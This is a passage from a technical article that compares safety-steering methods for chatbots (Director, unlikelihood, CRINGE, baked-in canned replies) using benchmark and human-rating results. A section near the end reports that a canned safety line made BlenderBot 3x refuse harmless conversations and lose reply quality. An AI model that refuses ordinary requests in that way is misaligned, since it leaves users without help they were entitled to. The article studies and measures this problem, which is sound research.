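Director scores the whole vocabulary with one matrix product. FUDGE's classifier takes each candidate as an input, but Director computes h without the candidates and uses each one only through its row of weights. Scoring therefore takes little compute, but it may be cruder, because Director has a single multiplication to account for how a word fits the text before it, while FUDGE's classifier can use every layer.

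Sharing the network also saves memory. In the version of Director that Arora and colleagues built on GPT-2 Medium, the second head adds 50,257 × 1,024 weights, or about 51 million, which is 15% of the model. The separate classifiers they used for FUDGE, PACER and reranking had 300 million parameters each.

The published paper illustrates decoding with the unfinished sentence "I like sports, but dislike". The table shows the results of applying the weighting rule to the five tokens in that illustration, rescaled to add up to 1.

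| Next token | Language-model head | Classifier head | Result at w = 1 | Result at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| being | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| dogs | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| sports | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| you | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Without guidance, greedy decoding would pick "sports", which contradicts the start of the sentence. The next most likely token is "you", which would make the sentence an insult. At w = 1, "the" is by far the most likely token, but sampling would still pick "sports" or "you" about 7% of the time. At w = 5, it would pick one of them less than once in a million tries.

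In this example, a single head detects both the contradiction and the insult, but in their experiments Arora and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of mistake and left the combination for future work.

### Training on two kinds of data

The language-model head trains on ordinary conversation with the usual loss, L_LM. The classifier head trains on messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and its loss at each token is

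L_class = −log P(correct label | text so far + next token)

The full training loss is

L = L_LM + γ × L_class

where γ sets how much the classification counts. (The paper also uses the letter γ for the guidance strength w, but they are separate settings.)

Training alternates between a batch of Reddit conversations, which trains the language-model head, and a batch of labelled messages, which trains the classifier head. Both kinds of batch also update the shared network. The abusive messages in the labelled data never enter the language-model loss, so the chatbot can learn to recognise them without learning to write them. It can still learn abuse from Reddit, and the classifier head has to suppress it during decoding.

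The labelled messages came from Wikipedia Toxic Comments, Build-it Break-it Fix-it and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Each label applies to a whole message, so Arora and colleagues copied it to every token in the message, as in FUDGE.

Most of these messages stand alone, but an encoder-decoder model needs both an input message and a reply, so Arora and colleagues used the same message for both. For example, the encoder receives "You are a complete idiot", and the classifier head labels the same sentence token by token as if it were the reply. They also tried leaving the encoder's input empty and using only the data with real conversations, but copying the message worked best on the validation data.

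This is a strange way to train a classifier that is supposed to predict how an unfinished message will end. The encoder has already read "idiot" by the time the decoder reaches "You", so the network has nothing left to predict. But copying the message also teaches the classifier head that repeating an abusive message is unsafe, which may be useful because the plain chatbot's replies often reuse offensive words from the user's message.

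### One label for the whole vocabulary

The classifier head scores every possible next token at each position, but a training message contains only one of them. Arora (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training*, that the loss therefore applies only to the sigmoid of the token that comes next. In the unsafe message "You are a complete idiot", for example, "idiot" gets the label "unsafe", but "moron" and "gentleman" get no label because nobody has said whether the message would be safe with either word in its place.

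An ordinary language model doesn't have this problem, because the softmax makes the tokens compete and every logit gets a training signal.

The unlabelled sigmoids still get some training. Each word, such as "moron" or "gentleman", uses the same row of weights at every position, so labelled messages that contain the word train that row. But a word that is rare in the labelled data gets little training, and its scores may be close to arbitrary. Strong guidance magnifies these errors. If one rare word happens to score 0.95 and another 0.5, w = 5 multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 25.

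Arora and colleagues tried to fix this with explicit label normalisation, which adds another term to the training loss:

δ × average of (P(safe | text so far + v) − 0.5)² over all tokens v except the actual next one

This pulls the unlabelled scores towards 0.5. Tokens with the same score keep their relative probabilities from the language-model head, so the classifier no longer reorders words it has learned nothing about. Director's best safety model uses a δ of 0.5.

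However, a score of 0.5 still puts a token at a disadvantage against tokens with higher scores. At w = 5, a token that scores 0.99 gains a factor of about 30 over one that scores 0.5. Words that appear often in safe training messages could therefore displace rarer words that are equally harmless. This would make replies more generic, though Arora and colleagues did not test for it.

### Why the guidance has to be so strong

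Director decodes with the weighting rule, using the classifier head's score as the second factor. An operator can change w without retraining the model. Arora and colleagues chose w = 5 for safety, while their best model for avoiding contradictions used 1 and their best for avoiding repetition used 0.8.

One reason may be that real safety scores are less extreme than those in the illustration. In an abusive reply by the plain chatbot, shown in the published paper, the classifier head scored the tokens it labelled toxic between 0.19 and 0.35, and another token 0.63. If a harmless alternative to the worst token scored 0.63, w = 1 would improve its odds only about threefold, while w = 5 would improve them about 400-fold.

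Decoding depends on how a token scores relative to its alternatives, and by this measure the classifier head did better. Arora and colleagues report that the problematic tokens ranked in the bottom tenth of the vocabulary.

Raising w made replies safer but steadily lowered generation F1. A smaller γ during training also made the chatbot safer, which is surprising because a smaller γ gives the classifier's loss less weight. The paper doesn't explain this result. Its appendix lists the chosen model's γ as 0.2 in one place and 0.1 in another. The 0.2 appears alongside the label-normalisation setting, so the two values may belong to different versions of Director.

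### The safety test

The test used hostile comments from Wikipedia Toxic Comments as the user's messages. The plain chatbot was a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot trained only on Reddit, without the later training on polite conversation. A 300-million-parameter classifier classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Arora and colleagues also measured generation F1 on ConvAI2 to check that ordinary conversation hadn't suffered.

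| Method | Safe-reply rate | Generation F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| Reranker | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.154 | 1.988 |
| PACER | 0.731 | 0.155 | 3.726 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| Director with label normalisation | 0.933 | 0.158 | 0.286 |
| Director with a frozen core | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.523 |

Director cut the share of unsafe replies from 39.3% to 9.7%, and adding label normalisation lowered it to 6.7%. Reranking, the best alternative, left 25.4% of replies unsafe.

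The reranker should have had an advantage because, according to the appendix, it used the evaluation classifier itself. It could have found a reply that the classifier would accept whenever beam search produced one. Its score of 74.6% therefore suggests that every candidate was unsafe for about a quarter of the hostile messages. Unlike a better reranker, Director can fix this because it changes which replies the chatbot generates.

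F1 barely differs between the methods, but it is weak evidence of how good the replies to toxic messages are, and those replies matter most. ConvAI2 consists of friendly small talk, where the classifier head has little to suppress. A chatbot that gave the same apology to every insult could have kept the same F1. Arora and colleagues also had to report scores on the validation data they had used to choose each method's settings, because the ConvAI2 test set is hidden.

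### Human raters were less impressed

The judge was trained on the same three datasets as Director's classifier head. Arora and colleagues call it independent, and it is a separate network, but classifiers trained on the same data tend to miss the same kinds of abuse. The judge is therefore more likely to miss abusive replies that Director's head missed.

Across 150 hostile messages, people judged 107 of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 of the plain chatbot's.

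| Chatbot | Safe according to the classifier | Safe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 61% | 36% |
| Director | 90% | 71% |

The human ratings confirm that Director helps, with an improvement of 35 percentage points, slightly more than the 30 measured with the classifier. But the raters judged only 71% of Director's replies safe, which doesn't support the claim that nine in ten are. With 150 replies, the margin of error is about seven points either way, far too small to explain the difference.

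The judge had seemed reliable because it agreed with human labels on about 94% of Wikipedia comments and did about equally well on safe and unsafe ones. But people wrote those comments, and a chatbot's reply can be offensive in ways that depend on the message it answers. The human raters may also have used a stricter standard than the people who labelled the Wikipedia comments.

A rough calculation suggests that the classifier used for evaluation missed a larger share of unsafe replies from Director than from the plain chatbot. People found 64% of the plain chatbot's replies unsafe, and the classifier flagged 39%. For Director, the figures are 29% and 10%. If the classifier raised no false alarms, it missed nearly two fifths of the plain chatbot's unsafe replies and about two thirds of Director's. One would expect this if Director had removed most of the abuse that both its own classifier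 and the evaluation classifier can detect, and left the abuse that neither can.

The raters also chose the better of the two replies. They preferred Director's 67 times and the plain chatbot's 17 times, with 66 ties, so Director's safer replies can't usually have been so dull or irrelevant that people liked the abusive ones better. Nobody rated the replies from the reranker, FUDGE or PACER, so the evidence that Director is safer than those methods comes entirely from the classifier.

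### How strong was the competition?

FUDGE's safe-reply rate was only two points above the plain chatbot's, which is surprisingly poor given that FUDGE uses the same decoding rule and training data as Director. One likely cause is that Arora and colleagues limited it to ten candidate tokens instead of the original 200, and after an insult all ten may lead to abuse.

FUDGE may also have used weaker guidance. The paper describes it as multiplying the two probabilities, which means w = 1, although it also mentions trying several mixing weights across the methods. The contradiction test fits this explanation. Director's best setting there was also w = 1, and FUDGE came much closer to it with the same ten candidates, scoring 88.0% to Director's 92.1%. A fairer safety test would have given FUDGE w = 5 and more candidates, but more candidates would have made it even slower.

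Arora and colleagues chose FUDGE as a baseline because it had already outperformed PPLM. They did not run PPLM, GeDi or DExperts. The choice of FUDGE is reasonable, but it leaves GeDi untested. Arora's thesis lists GeDi among the methods that Director outperforms, but its safety tests don't include GeDi either.

*Click* (2023), which presents a later method for training models to avoid toxic text, compares Director with GeDi and DExperts. On the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test set, Director had a toxicity score of 0.164 (lower is better), slightly better than GeDi's 0.187. DExperts scored 0.303, and Click's own method did best, at 0.084. Click's developers had no obvious reason to favour Director over GeDi, so the ranking of the older methods is more trustworthy than Click's own lead.

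### Is it as fast as a plain chatbot?

In the safety test, Director took 0.316 seconds per reply, 39% longer than the plain chatbot's 0.228 seconds, although Arora and colleagues describe it as almost as fast. The reranker was also faster than Director, at 0.247 seconds.

These timings are too noisy for such fine comparisons. Freezing the core and adding label normalisation change only how Director trains, so all three versions do the same work for each token, yet they took 0.316, 0.523 and 0.286 seconds per reply. Differences in reply length could explain some of this, since the paper doesn't report time per token. In the contradiction test, Director took 0.190 seconds and the plain chatbot 0.195, although adding a classifier head can't make the same network faster.

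This particular chatbot's architecture is also a reason to expect some slowdown. Arora and colleagues point out that an output layer takes little computation compared with the rest of a large transformer. But most of this transformer is in the encoder, and only the two decoder layers run again for each new token. A second output layer therefore adds relatively more work than it would in a model with dozens of decoder layers.

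Director's speed advantage over FUDGE and PACER is much too large to be noise. In the safety test, FUDGE took six times as long as Director even with its ten candidates, and PACER took twelve times as long. In the contradiction test, both took about 40 times as long as Director. The reranker's main disadvantage is that it needs memory for its own 300-million-parameter classifier.

### Leaving the original chatbot unchanged

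Training both heads together changes the chatbot even when guidance is off. Setting w = 0 stops the classifier from influencing which tokens are chosen, but the shared network has still learned from the labelled messages. An operator who has already tested a chatbot thoroughly may not want to change it in this way.

Arora and colleagues therefore tried freezing the whole chatbot and training only the classifier head. At w = 0, this version is identical to the original chatbot. The frozen version's safe-reply rate was 77.5%, compared with 90.3% for the full version. They conclude that freezing doesn't work well, because the classifier is weaker when it can't adapt the layers below it.

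That verdict seems too harsh, because the frozen version still scored higher than the reranker, FUDGE and PACER while adding only one layer and leaving the language model unchanged. In the contradiction test it scored 91.4%, less than a point below the full version. A Reddit chatbot's hidden states apparently contain most of the information a classifier needs to detect contradictions, but less of what it needs to detect abuse.

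A developer could also compromise by giving the classifier head some layers of its own. Arora and colleagues report that this improved the classifier's accuracy in preliminary experiments. The extra layers use memory and slow decoding somewhat, so the design loses some of its efficiency advantage over a separate classifier.

### A chatbot with 3 billion parameters

The safety test also included a larger BlenderBot, with the same training settings for Director as before.

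| Method | Safe-reply rate, 400 million parameters | Safe-reply rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.607 | 0.561 |
| Reranker | 0.746 | 0.666 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.598 |
| PACER | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.862 |

Every method did worse with the larger model, probably because a larger model trained on Reddit imitates Reddit better, including its replies to abuse. Director led the plain chatbot by about 30 points at both sizes, and its F1 of 0.155 was close to the plain chatbot's 0.156.

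The classifier still rated 13.8% of Director's replies unsafe. Human ratings of the smaller model suggest that the true figure is higher, but Arora and colleagues don't report human ratings for the larger one. They also don't report timings for the larger model, where Director's speed advantage should be easiest to see. Retuning γ and w might have recovered some of the lost safety.

### The same design for contradictions and repetition

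A classifier head can learn to avoid any mistake for which labelled examples exist. For contradictions, Arora and colleagues used DECODE, a collection of conversations in which people marked statements that contradicted earlier ones. They then used a classifier to measure how often each chatbot avoided contradicting itself.

Director reached 92.1%, or 94.2% with label normalisation, compared with 91.5% for PACER, 87.0% for the reranker and 77.0% for the plain chatbot. Director was therefore only slightly better than the best alternative, whereas it was far ahead in the safety test. Its large lead there seems to depend on nearly all of the chatbot's likely replies being bad, as they are after an insult.

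Repetition can be labelled without human annotators. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium write text, then used a program to mark each token that belonged to a repeated phrase. These labels are more precise than the safety labels because they apply to individual tokens rather than whole messages. With the best labelling scheme, the average number of repeated three-token sequences in a text fell from 14.96 to 1.48, while F1 fell only from 0.117 to 0.115.

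Director's texts were also shorter, at about 30 tokens instead of 51, which left less room for repetition. To control for length, Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write exactly 60 tokens with and without Director. Director still reduced the number of repeated three-token sequences from 12.1 to 1.4.

A much simpler method, forbidding beam search from using any three-token sequence twice, did about as well as Director on the paper's overall repetition score. It takes a few lines of code and no training. Toxicity has no equally simple rule, since banning words misses most offensive replies.

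One of the repetition examples shows how narrow this kind of control is. The prompt was a headline about a Canadian woman who had survived three days stranded in her car. Plain GPT-2 copied the headline over and over. Director wrote a fluent news report, but it said the woman "has died". The classifier head had learned to detect repetition, not factual errors.

### The price of safer replies

When a user insults it, Director tends to apologise or disagree politely. In one example, someone tells the chatbot to stop sending harassing messages. The plain chatbot swears back, while Director writes, "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." When someone insults a third person, Director replies that the person is a nice guy, while the plain chatbot joins in with its own insult.

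Arora and colleagues acknowledge that some of these replies are generic or only loosely connected to the user's message. One user complains that Nancy, a Wikipedia administrator, is bad at her job. The plain chatbot calls her "a terrible person", while Director asks what happened to Nancy Pelosi, the American politician. Another user says he is giving up editing Wikipedia, and Director thanks him for the offer but says it doesn't have the time. Both of Director's replies are safe and would count as successes in the safe-reply rate.

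Arora and colleagues suggest that changing the subject might be a good way to respond to abuse. That may be true of insults, but it would be a problem if a user were angry for a good reason and needed an answer. Neither the safe-reply rate nor F1 on small talk would detect this problem, and in the human test, raters chose the better reply without judging safety and relevance separately.

Sharing one network between two tasks slightly raised the language-model head's perplexity in some experiments, presumably because the shared layers couldn't suit both heads perfectly. Arora and colleagues think a larger model might have enough capacity to avoid this, but they did not test the idea on the largest models of the time.

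Director also makes the classifier harder to update. A developer can retrain a separate filter on its own, but adding new labels under Director's full training method requires retraining the shared network and testing the language model again. The frozen version avoids this but is less safe.

Like a filter, the guidance does not protect against someone who has the model's weights, because they can set w to 0 or, as with PPLM, reverse the steering.

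Director also needs labelled examples of whatever the chatbot should avoid. Ordinary language-model training needs only text, whereas people had to label the hundreds of thousands of messages used to train Director's safety classifier. A program can label repetition, but it can label insults only if a good toxicity classifier already exists, and Director would learn that classifier's mistakes.

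## Unlikelihood and CRINGE: training the model itself against toxic replies

Director trains a second output layer to recognise abuse and uses it while the chatbot writes. The same labelled examples can instead be used during training to change the language model's own probabilities. The finished chatbot then decodes normally, without a classifier or a guidance strength setting.

### The unlikelihood loss

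Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For a token that the model should not write, they add this penalty to the training loss:

L = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the unwanted token. The penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and close to zero at p = 0.01. Training applies the penalty to every token of a reply labelled toxic and the ordinary loss to safe text. A constant α sets the weight of the penalty.

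The derivatives of the penalty show what one training step does to the logits. Call the marked token c and any other token i. The softmax function gives ∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c(1 − p_c) and ∂p_c/∂z_i = −p_c p_i, and the derivative of −log(1 − p_c) with respect to p_c is 1/(1 − p_c). Multiplying these gives

∂L/∂z_c = p_c

∂L/∂z_i = −p_c × p_i / (1 − p_c)

To reduce the loss, training lowers the marked token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The increases add up to exactly the size of the decrease.

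Suppose a toxic training reply is "You are a complete idiot" and the vocabulary has only three possible endings. The table shows one step of size 1.

| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot (marked) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| moron | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 |
| gentleman | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.26 |

The most likely ending is now a different insult. "Moron" has even gained on "gentleman", from 1.5 times as likely to about 1.7 times.

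Training a real network changes weights that many tokens share, rather than changing each logit separately. Similar words tend to have similar weights, so training against "idiot" may also make "moron" less likely. The table shows only the direct effect of the loss.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, criticise unlikelihood for raising the probability of unrelated tokens in this way. The problem is smaller for repetition, because each step of Welleck and colleagues' training also has a correct next token, and the ordinary loss on that token pushes all the others down. With α = 1 and one marked token, the unrelated tokens rise only if the marked token's probability is above 0.5. But nobody has written down what the chatbot should have said instead of a toxic reply, so there is no correct next token whose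 loss would offset the rise.

### Harmless words in toxic replies

The whole reply is labeled "toxic", so the penalty also applies to "You", "are", "a" and "complete". The penalty can be stronger for these words than for the insult, because the downward push on a token equals the probability the model gives it. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after "You", and "idiot" a probability of 0.05 after "You are a complete", the penalty pushes "are" down 12 times as hard.

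Safe replies that contain "You are" raise the phrase's probability again, so the damage depends on how many such replies the training data include. Marking only the offensive words would avoid the problem, but people would have to label every word, and many offensive replies contain no offensive word.

### The CRINGE loss

Jiang and colleagues' own solution is a loss that raises the logit of the correct next token relative to those of recently used tokens and leaves all other logits alone. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, repeats made up 50.9% of the four-token sequences in its greedy output with ordinary training, 33.9% with unlikelihood on single tokens and 0.8% with their loss, compared with 1.1% in human text. They describe the effect on perplexity as minor. It rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 on long passages, but from 26.0 to 64.0 on 50-token passages.

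This loss needs to know the correct next token, which a toxic reply doesn't provide. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, get around this by taking a substitute from the model itself. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". For each token of a toxic reply, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the conversation and the reply so far to get the logits.
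2. It takes the five most likely next tokens, leaving out the one in the toxic reply.
3. It draws one of the five at random, in proportion to their probabilities.
4. It computes the loss log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁻ is the logit of the toxic reply's token and s⁺ is the logit of the substitute.

The loss is small when the substitute's logit is well above the unwanted token's. Its gradient pushes the unwanted token's logit down and the substitute's up by the same amount, p⁻ / (p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ and p⁺ are the two tokens' probabilities.

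CRINGE can push down an unlikely insult much harder than unlikelihood does. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.05 and the substitute has 0.1, CRINGE pushes "idiot" down by 0.33, compared with 0.05 for unlikelihood. CRINGE still pushes down harmless words, but less relative to the insult. If "are" has a probability of 0.6 and its substitute has 0.1, the push on "are" is 0.86, which is less than three times the push on "idiot", compared with 12 times for unlikelihood.

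CRINGE doesn't remove the problem of the second insult. In the example with three endings, the program would draw "moron" as the substitute 60% of the time and raise its probability. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. A chatbot trained on Reddit may not be good enough to do that just after somebody has insulted it.

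A second round of training can correct this. The trained chatbot replies to the messages in the training set, a classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe, and the program adds the labeled replies to the training data and trains the chatbot again. If the first round taught the chatbot to write "moron" instead of "idiot", the classifier can flag "moron" and the loss can lower its probability. The chatbot also learns to imitate the safe replies, which supply some of the good examples that the original data lacked.

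### The safety comparison

Adolphs and colleagues repeated Director's safety test with the same 400-million-parameter Reddit chatbot, hostile Wikipedia comments and evaluation classifier. They copied the results for the reranker, FUDGE and PACER from the Director paper and trained the other models themselves.

Besides unlikelihood, CRINGE and Director, the researchers trained two other designs. "Director, shared" has no separate classifier head. It computes the safety scores from the language-model head's logits, after multiplying them by one learned number and adding another. The sigmoid-only model replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token, so training can push an unwanted token's probability towards zero without redistributing it to the other tokens.

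The last column comes from a separate check with Perspective API, which Adolphs and colleagues ran on some of the models.

| Method | Generation F1 | Safe-reply rate | Safe according to Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 15.9 | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| FUDGE | 15.4 | 62.8% | – |
| PACER | 15.5 | 73.1% | – |
| Reranker | 15.3 | 74.6% | – |
| Unlikelihood | 16.5 | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| Sigmoid-only | 16.5 | 94.7% | 97.0% |
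| Director | 16.4 | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Director, shared | 16.2 | 94.4% | – |
| CRINGE, one round | 16.5 | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 16.6 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All the newly trained models gained F1 over the plain chatbot, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, while the three methods that use a separate classifier lost 0.4 to 0.6. The gain probably comes from the extra training on safe messages, some of which are from conversations between people, and not from the penalties.

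Unlikelihood cut the share of unsafe replies from 40.6% to 13.3%. This was far better than reranking, but it left more than twice as many unsafe replies as Director or one round of CRINGE. The rise of other insults or the weak push on unlikely insults could explain the gap, but Adolphs and colleagues tested neither explanation.

Director, its shared version, the sigmoid-only model and one round of CRINGE use the same labels in quite different ways, but they all scored within a point of each other. Director also scored higher here than in its own paper, which reported 90.3%, or 93.3% with label normalisation. This may be because its language-model head was now also trained on the safe messages in the labelled data.

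### What the second round adds

The second round of CRINGE cut unsafe replies from 5.5% to 0.1%. However, the classifier that scored the test had also labelled the replies the chatbot trained on in that round, so a near-perfect score was to be expected.

Perspective API was not used in training, and by its scores the second round still cut unsafe replies from 2.5% to 0.1%, so the improvement is probably real. But Perspective API flagged no unsafe replies from Director, so CRINGE's lead over Director depends on which classifier is used to score the replies. On the validation prompts, CRINGE was ahead again by Perspective API's scores, 99.6% to 97.7%.

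The comparison is also uneven because only CRINGE had a second round, though Director and the unlikelihood model could train on their own labelled replies too. The fair comparison is after one round, when Director and CRINGE are about equal.

Adolphs and colleagues report no human ratings of safety. In Director's original test, the classifier accepted 90% of its replies but people accepted only 71%, so the 99.9% figure is probably too high as well.

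The sample replies are another reason for caution. All three CRINGE replies printed next to hostile prompts begin with "I'm sorry". One continues, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." An apology is a fitting reply to someone who has just called the chatbot a pig, but the chatbot may have learned to answer any hostile message in much the same way. F1 on friendly small talk would not show whether it has.

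The methods ranked in a similar order on contradictions, but the gaps were smaller. The share of replies without a contradiction was 92.3% for unlikelihood, 94.7% for Director, 95.3% for one round of CRINGE and 96.5% for two.

### Director against unlikelihood on repetition

Arora and colleagues had also compared Director with unlikelihood, but only on repetition. Their repetition score is a weighted sum over repeated sequences of one to five tokens, and lower is better.

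| Method | Repetition score | Generation F1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 74.75 | 0.117 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 0.114 | 37.2 |
| Director | 20.50 | 0.115 | 30.3 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 0.119 | 29.7 |

Token-level unlikelihood penalises words that occur earlier in a human-written training text. In the sequence-level version, the model generates its own continuations during training, a program finds the repeated phrases in them, and the loss penalises those tokens. This takes more compute in training, but it beat Director on both repetition and F1.

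The result doesn't carry over to toxicity, mainly because of the labels. Repetition labels mark single tokens, so the penalty applies only to those tokens, but a toxic label covers harmless words too. Checking new replies for toxicity also requires a classifier that makes errors, while a program can check every new continuation for repetition without mistakes and with almost no computation.

If a model is about to repeat a phrase, most other words would be an improvement, so raising the probability of all of them does little harm. But if its most likely next word is an insult, the next most likely words may be insults too. None of these papers tested sequence-level unlikelihood, the version that beat Director on repetition, on toxic replies.

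### Director trained on user feedback

Users can supply labels for many other faults. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked crowdworkers to get help from chatbots that could search the internet, with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, they said what had gone wrong and suggested a better search query, search result or reply.

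The researchers trained Director's classifier head on the satisfactory/unsatisfactory marks. They tried this with two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, and had people rate the results in new conversations.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Marks, with a reranker | 36.1% | 53.7% |
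| Marks, with Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Suggested replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each stage of the search and reply | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Marks and corrections, with Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Director beat the reranker by less than two points with both chatbots. Its lead on toxic prompts had been about 16 points, so Director seems to help much less when the chatbot's candidates already include some good replies. The workers' overall ratings of the conversations did not improve when Director used the marks alone, going from 3.09 to 3.07 out of five for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR.

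Corrections helped more than marks, which is consistent with the difficulty of learning from toxic replies that come without a better alternative. The best results came from using corrections to train the language-model head and marks to train the classifier head. These figures all measure satisfaction rather than safety.

Adolphs and colleagues later used the same conversations to compare training methods for BlenderBot 2. Averaged over all the evaluation data, F1 was 14.9 for the plain chatbot, 16.8 for Director, 17.5 for unlikelihood and for shared Director, and 17.8 for CRINGE. Unlikelihood's weakness on toxic prompts did not show up in this comparison.

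A second round of CRINGE raised F1 on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 but lowered it on new topics from 18.4 to 17.8. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model learned details of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. They did not check whether the second round of training on toxic replies had the same weakness, since the toxicity test prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

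### Why BlenderBot 3x used CRINGE

Meta collected many real conversations from BlenderBot 3's public deployment, including plenty of abuse. Xu and colleagues used these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They first built a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a message good or bad, and used it to label the chatbot's old messages. They then tried several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter version on those messages.

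Imitating everything the old chatbot had written raised the share of replies that the reward model rated as good from 83.3% to only 84.2%. Imitating what people had written lowered it to 79.0%, which is unsurprising given how many users were abusive. Imitating only the chatbot messages that the reward model rated as good raised it to 90.3%.

Adding the rejected messages as negative examples with the CRINGE loss gave 90.4% good replies, so they added almost nothing by this measure. They did raise F1 against expert-written replies from 16.6 to 17.5. A second round raised the share of good replies to 94.5%. (The paper's text gives 90.4% for two rounds, but its table gives that figure for one.) These percentages have the same weakness as CRINGE's safety score, because one reward model both labelled the training data and judged the results.

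Xu and colleagues chose CRINGE based on these tests and Adolphs and colleagues' results. CRINGE also leaves the architecture unchanged and doesn't need reinforcement learning, a more complicated kind of training in which the model learns from scores for its own replies. The tests on deployment data did not include Director.

### Baked-in replies and needless refusals

Training on good and bad messages in general did not make the 3-billion-parameter chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, its safe-reply rate fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model covers many things besides safety, and that some of the messages it labeled good were unsafe.

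They therefore tried several additions aimed only at safety. One used unsafe replies as negative examples with the CRINGE loss. The others used "baked-in" safety, a 2020 method that replaces unsafe replies with a canned line during training, so that the chatbot learns to write the line itself. In the table, the "good replies" column comes from the reward model, which rates general quality, and the last two columns come from a safety classifier.

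| Training | Good replies | Generation F1 | Safe, ordinary conversations | Safe, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3-billion-parameter model | 83.3% | 16.5 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| CRINGE on good and bad messages | 90.4% | 17.5 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| + unsafe replies as negative examples | 71.3% | 12.3 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| + one canned line | 39.7% | 13.8 | 100% | 99.4% |
| + varied canned lines | 87.7% | 15.6 | 100% | 99.4% |
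| + varied lines, with negative examples of needless use | 90.4% | 17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| + all of these except the single line | 88.8% | 17.4 | 100% | 99.8% |

Training on negative examples alone barely improved safety and did a lot of damage to the chatbot, which often wrote incoherent messages. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which taught the chatbot what not to say but not what to say instead. By contrast, CRINGE scored 94.5% in the earlier safety test, but the labelled data there also contained many safe messages to imitate, which may explain much of its success.

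A single canned line nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but the chatbot used it so often in harmless conversations that only 39.7% of its replies counted as good. Varied lines helped, making the replies less repetitive and letting the chatbot link the refusal to the subject under discussion. To create them, the program picked a topic from the user's last message and inserted it in one of several templates, such as one in which the chatbot says the topic seems sensitive "in this context".

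Xu and colleagues paired harmless conversations with canned lines and used those pairs as negative examples to stop the remaining needless refusals. Quality returned to 90.4%, and safety in the most hostile conversations stayed above 99%. Negative examples worked well because the ordinary training data already showed the chatbot how to reply to harmless messages, so it only had to learn when not to use the canned line.

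The paper infers needless refusals from the drop in quality and F1 rather than counting them directly. The classifier that gave the near-perfect safety scores had also picked out the unsafe training examples. Still, a canned refusal is easy to recognise as safe, so these scores are more believable than they would be for free-form replies.

### The full-size chatbot

Xu and colleagues describe three rounds of CRINGE training for the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x. They do not mention baked-in replies at this size, and the chatbot kept a separate safety filter. They also discarded approved messages from users whose conversations contained unsafe ones.

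Crowdworkers rated replies in 213 conversations. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3 to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. These human ratings are better evidence than the reward model's scores. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, but the researchers had selected conversations that seemed safe, so the test is weak evidence of how the chatbot responds to abuse. In the small trial on the public website, users marked 0.07% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, about half the rate for its predecessor, but the difference was only a few messages.

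### Preference training

Preference training also uses negative examples, but in pairs. Annotators choose between two replies to the same message, and the rejected reply only has to be worse than the chosen one. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training, uses the loss −log σ(β × (r_chosen − r_rejected)), where r is how much the log-probability of a whole reply has risen since training began, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a constant. CRINGE's loss has the same form, with the logits of two tokens in place of the scores of two replies. Using pairs solves some of the problems above. An annotator chose the alternative, so it doesn't have to come from the model's own predictions, and if both replies begin with "You are", those words cancel out and receive no penalty. But if both replies are abusive, training still makes the milder one more likely relative to the other,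 much as CRINGE can make a second insult more likely.

### No cost at run time, but a fixed strength

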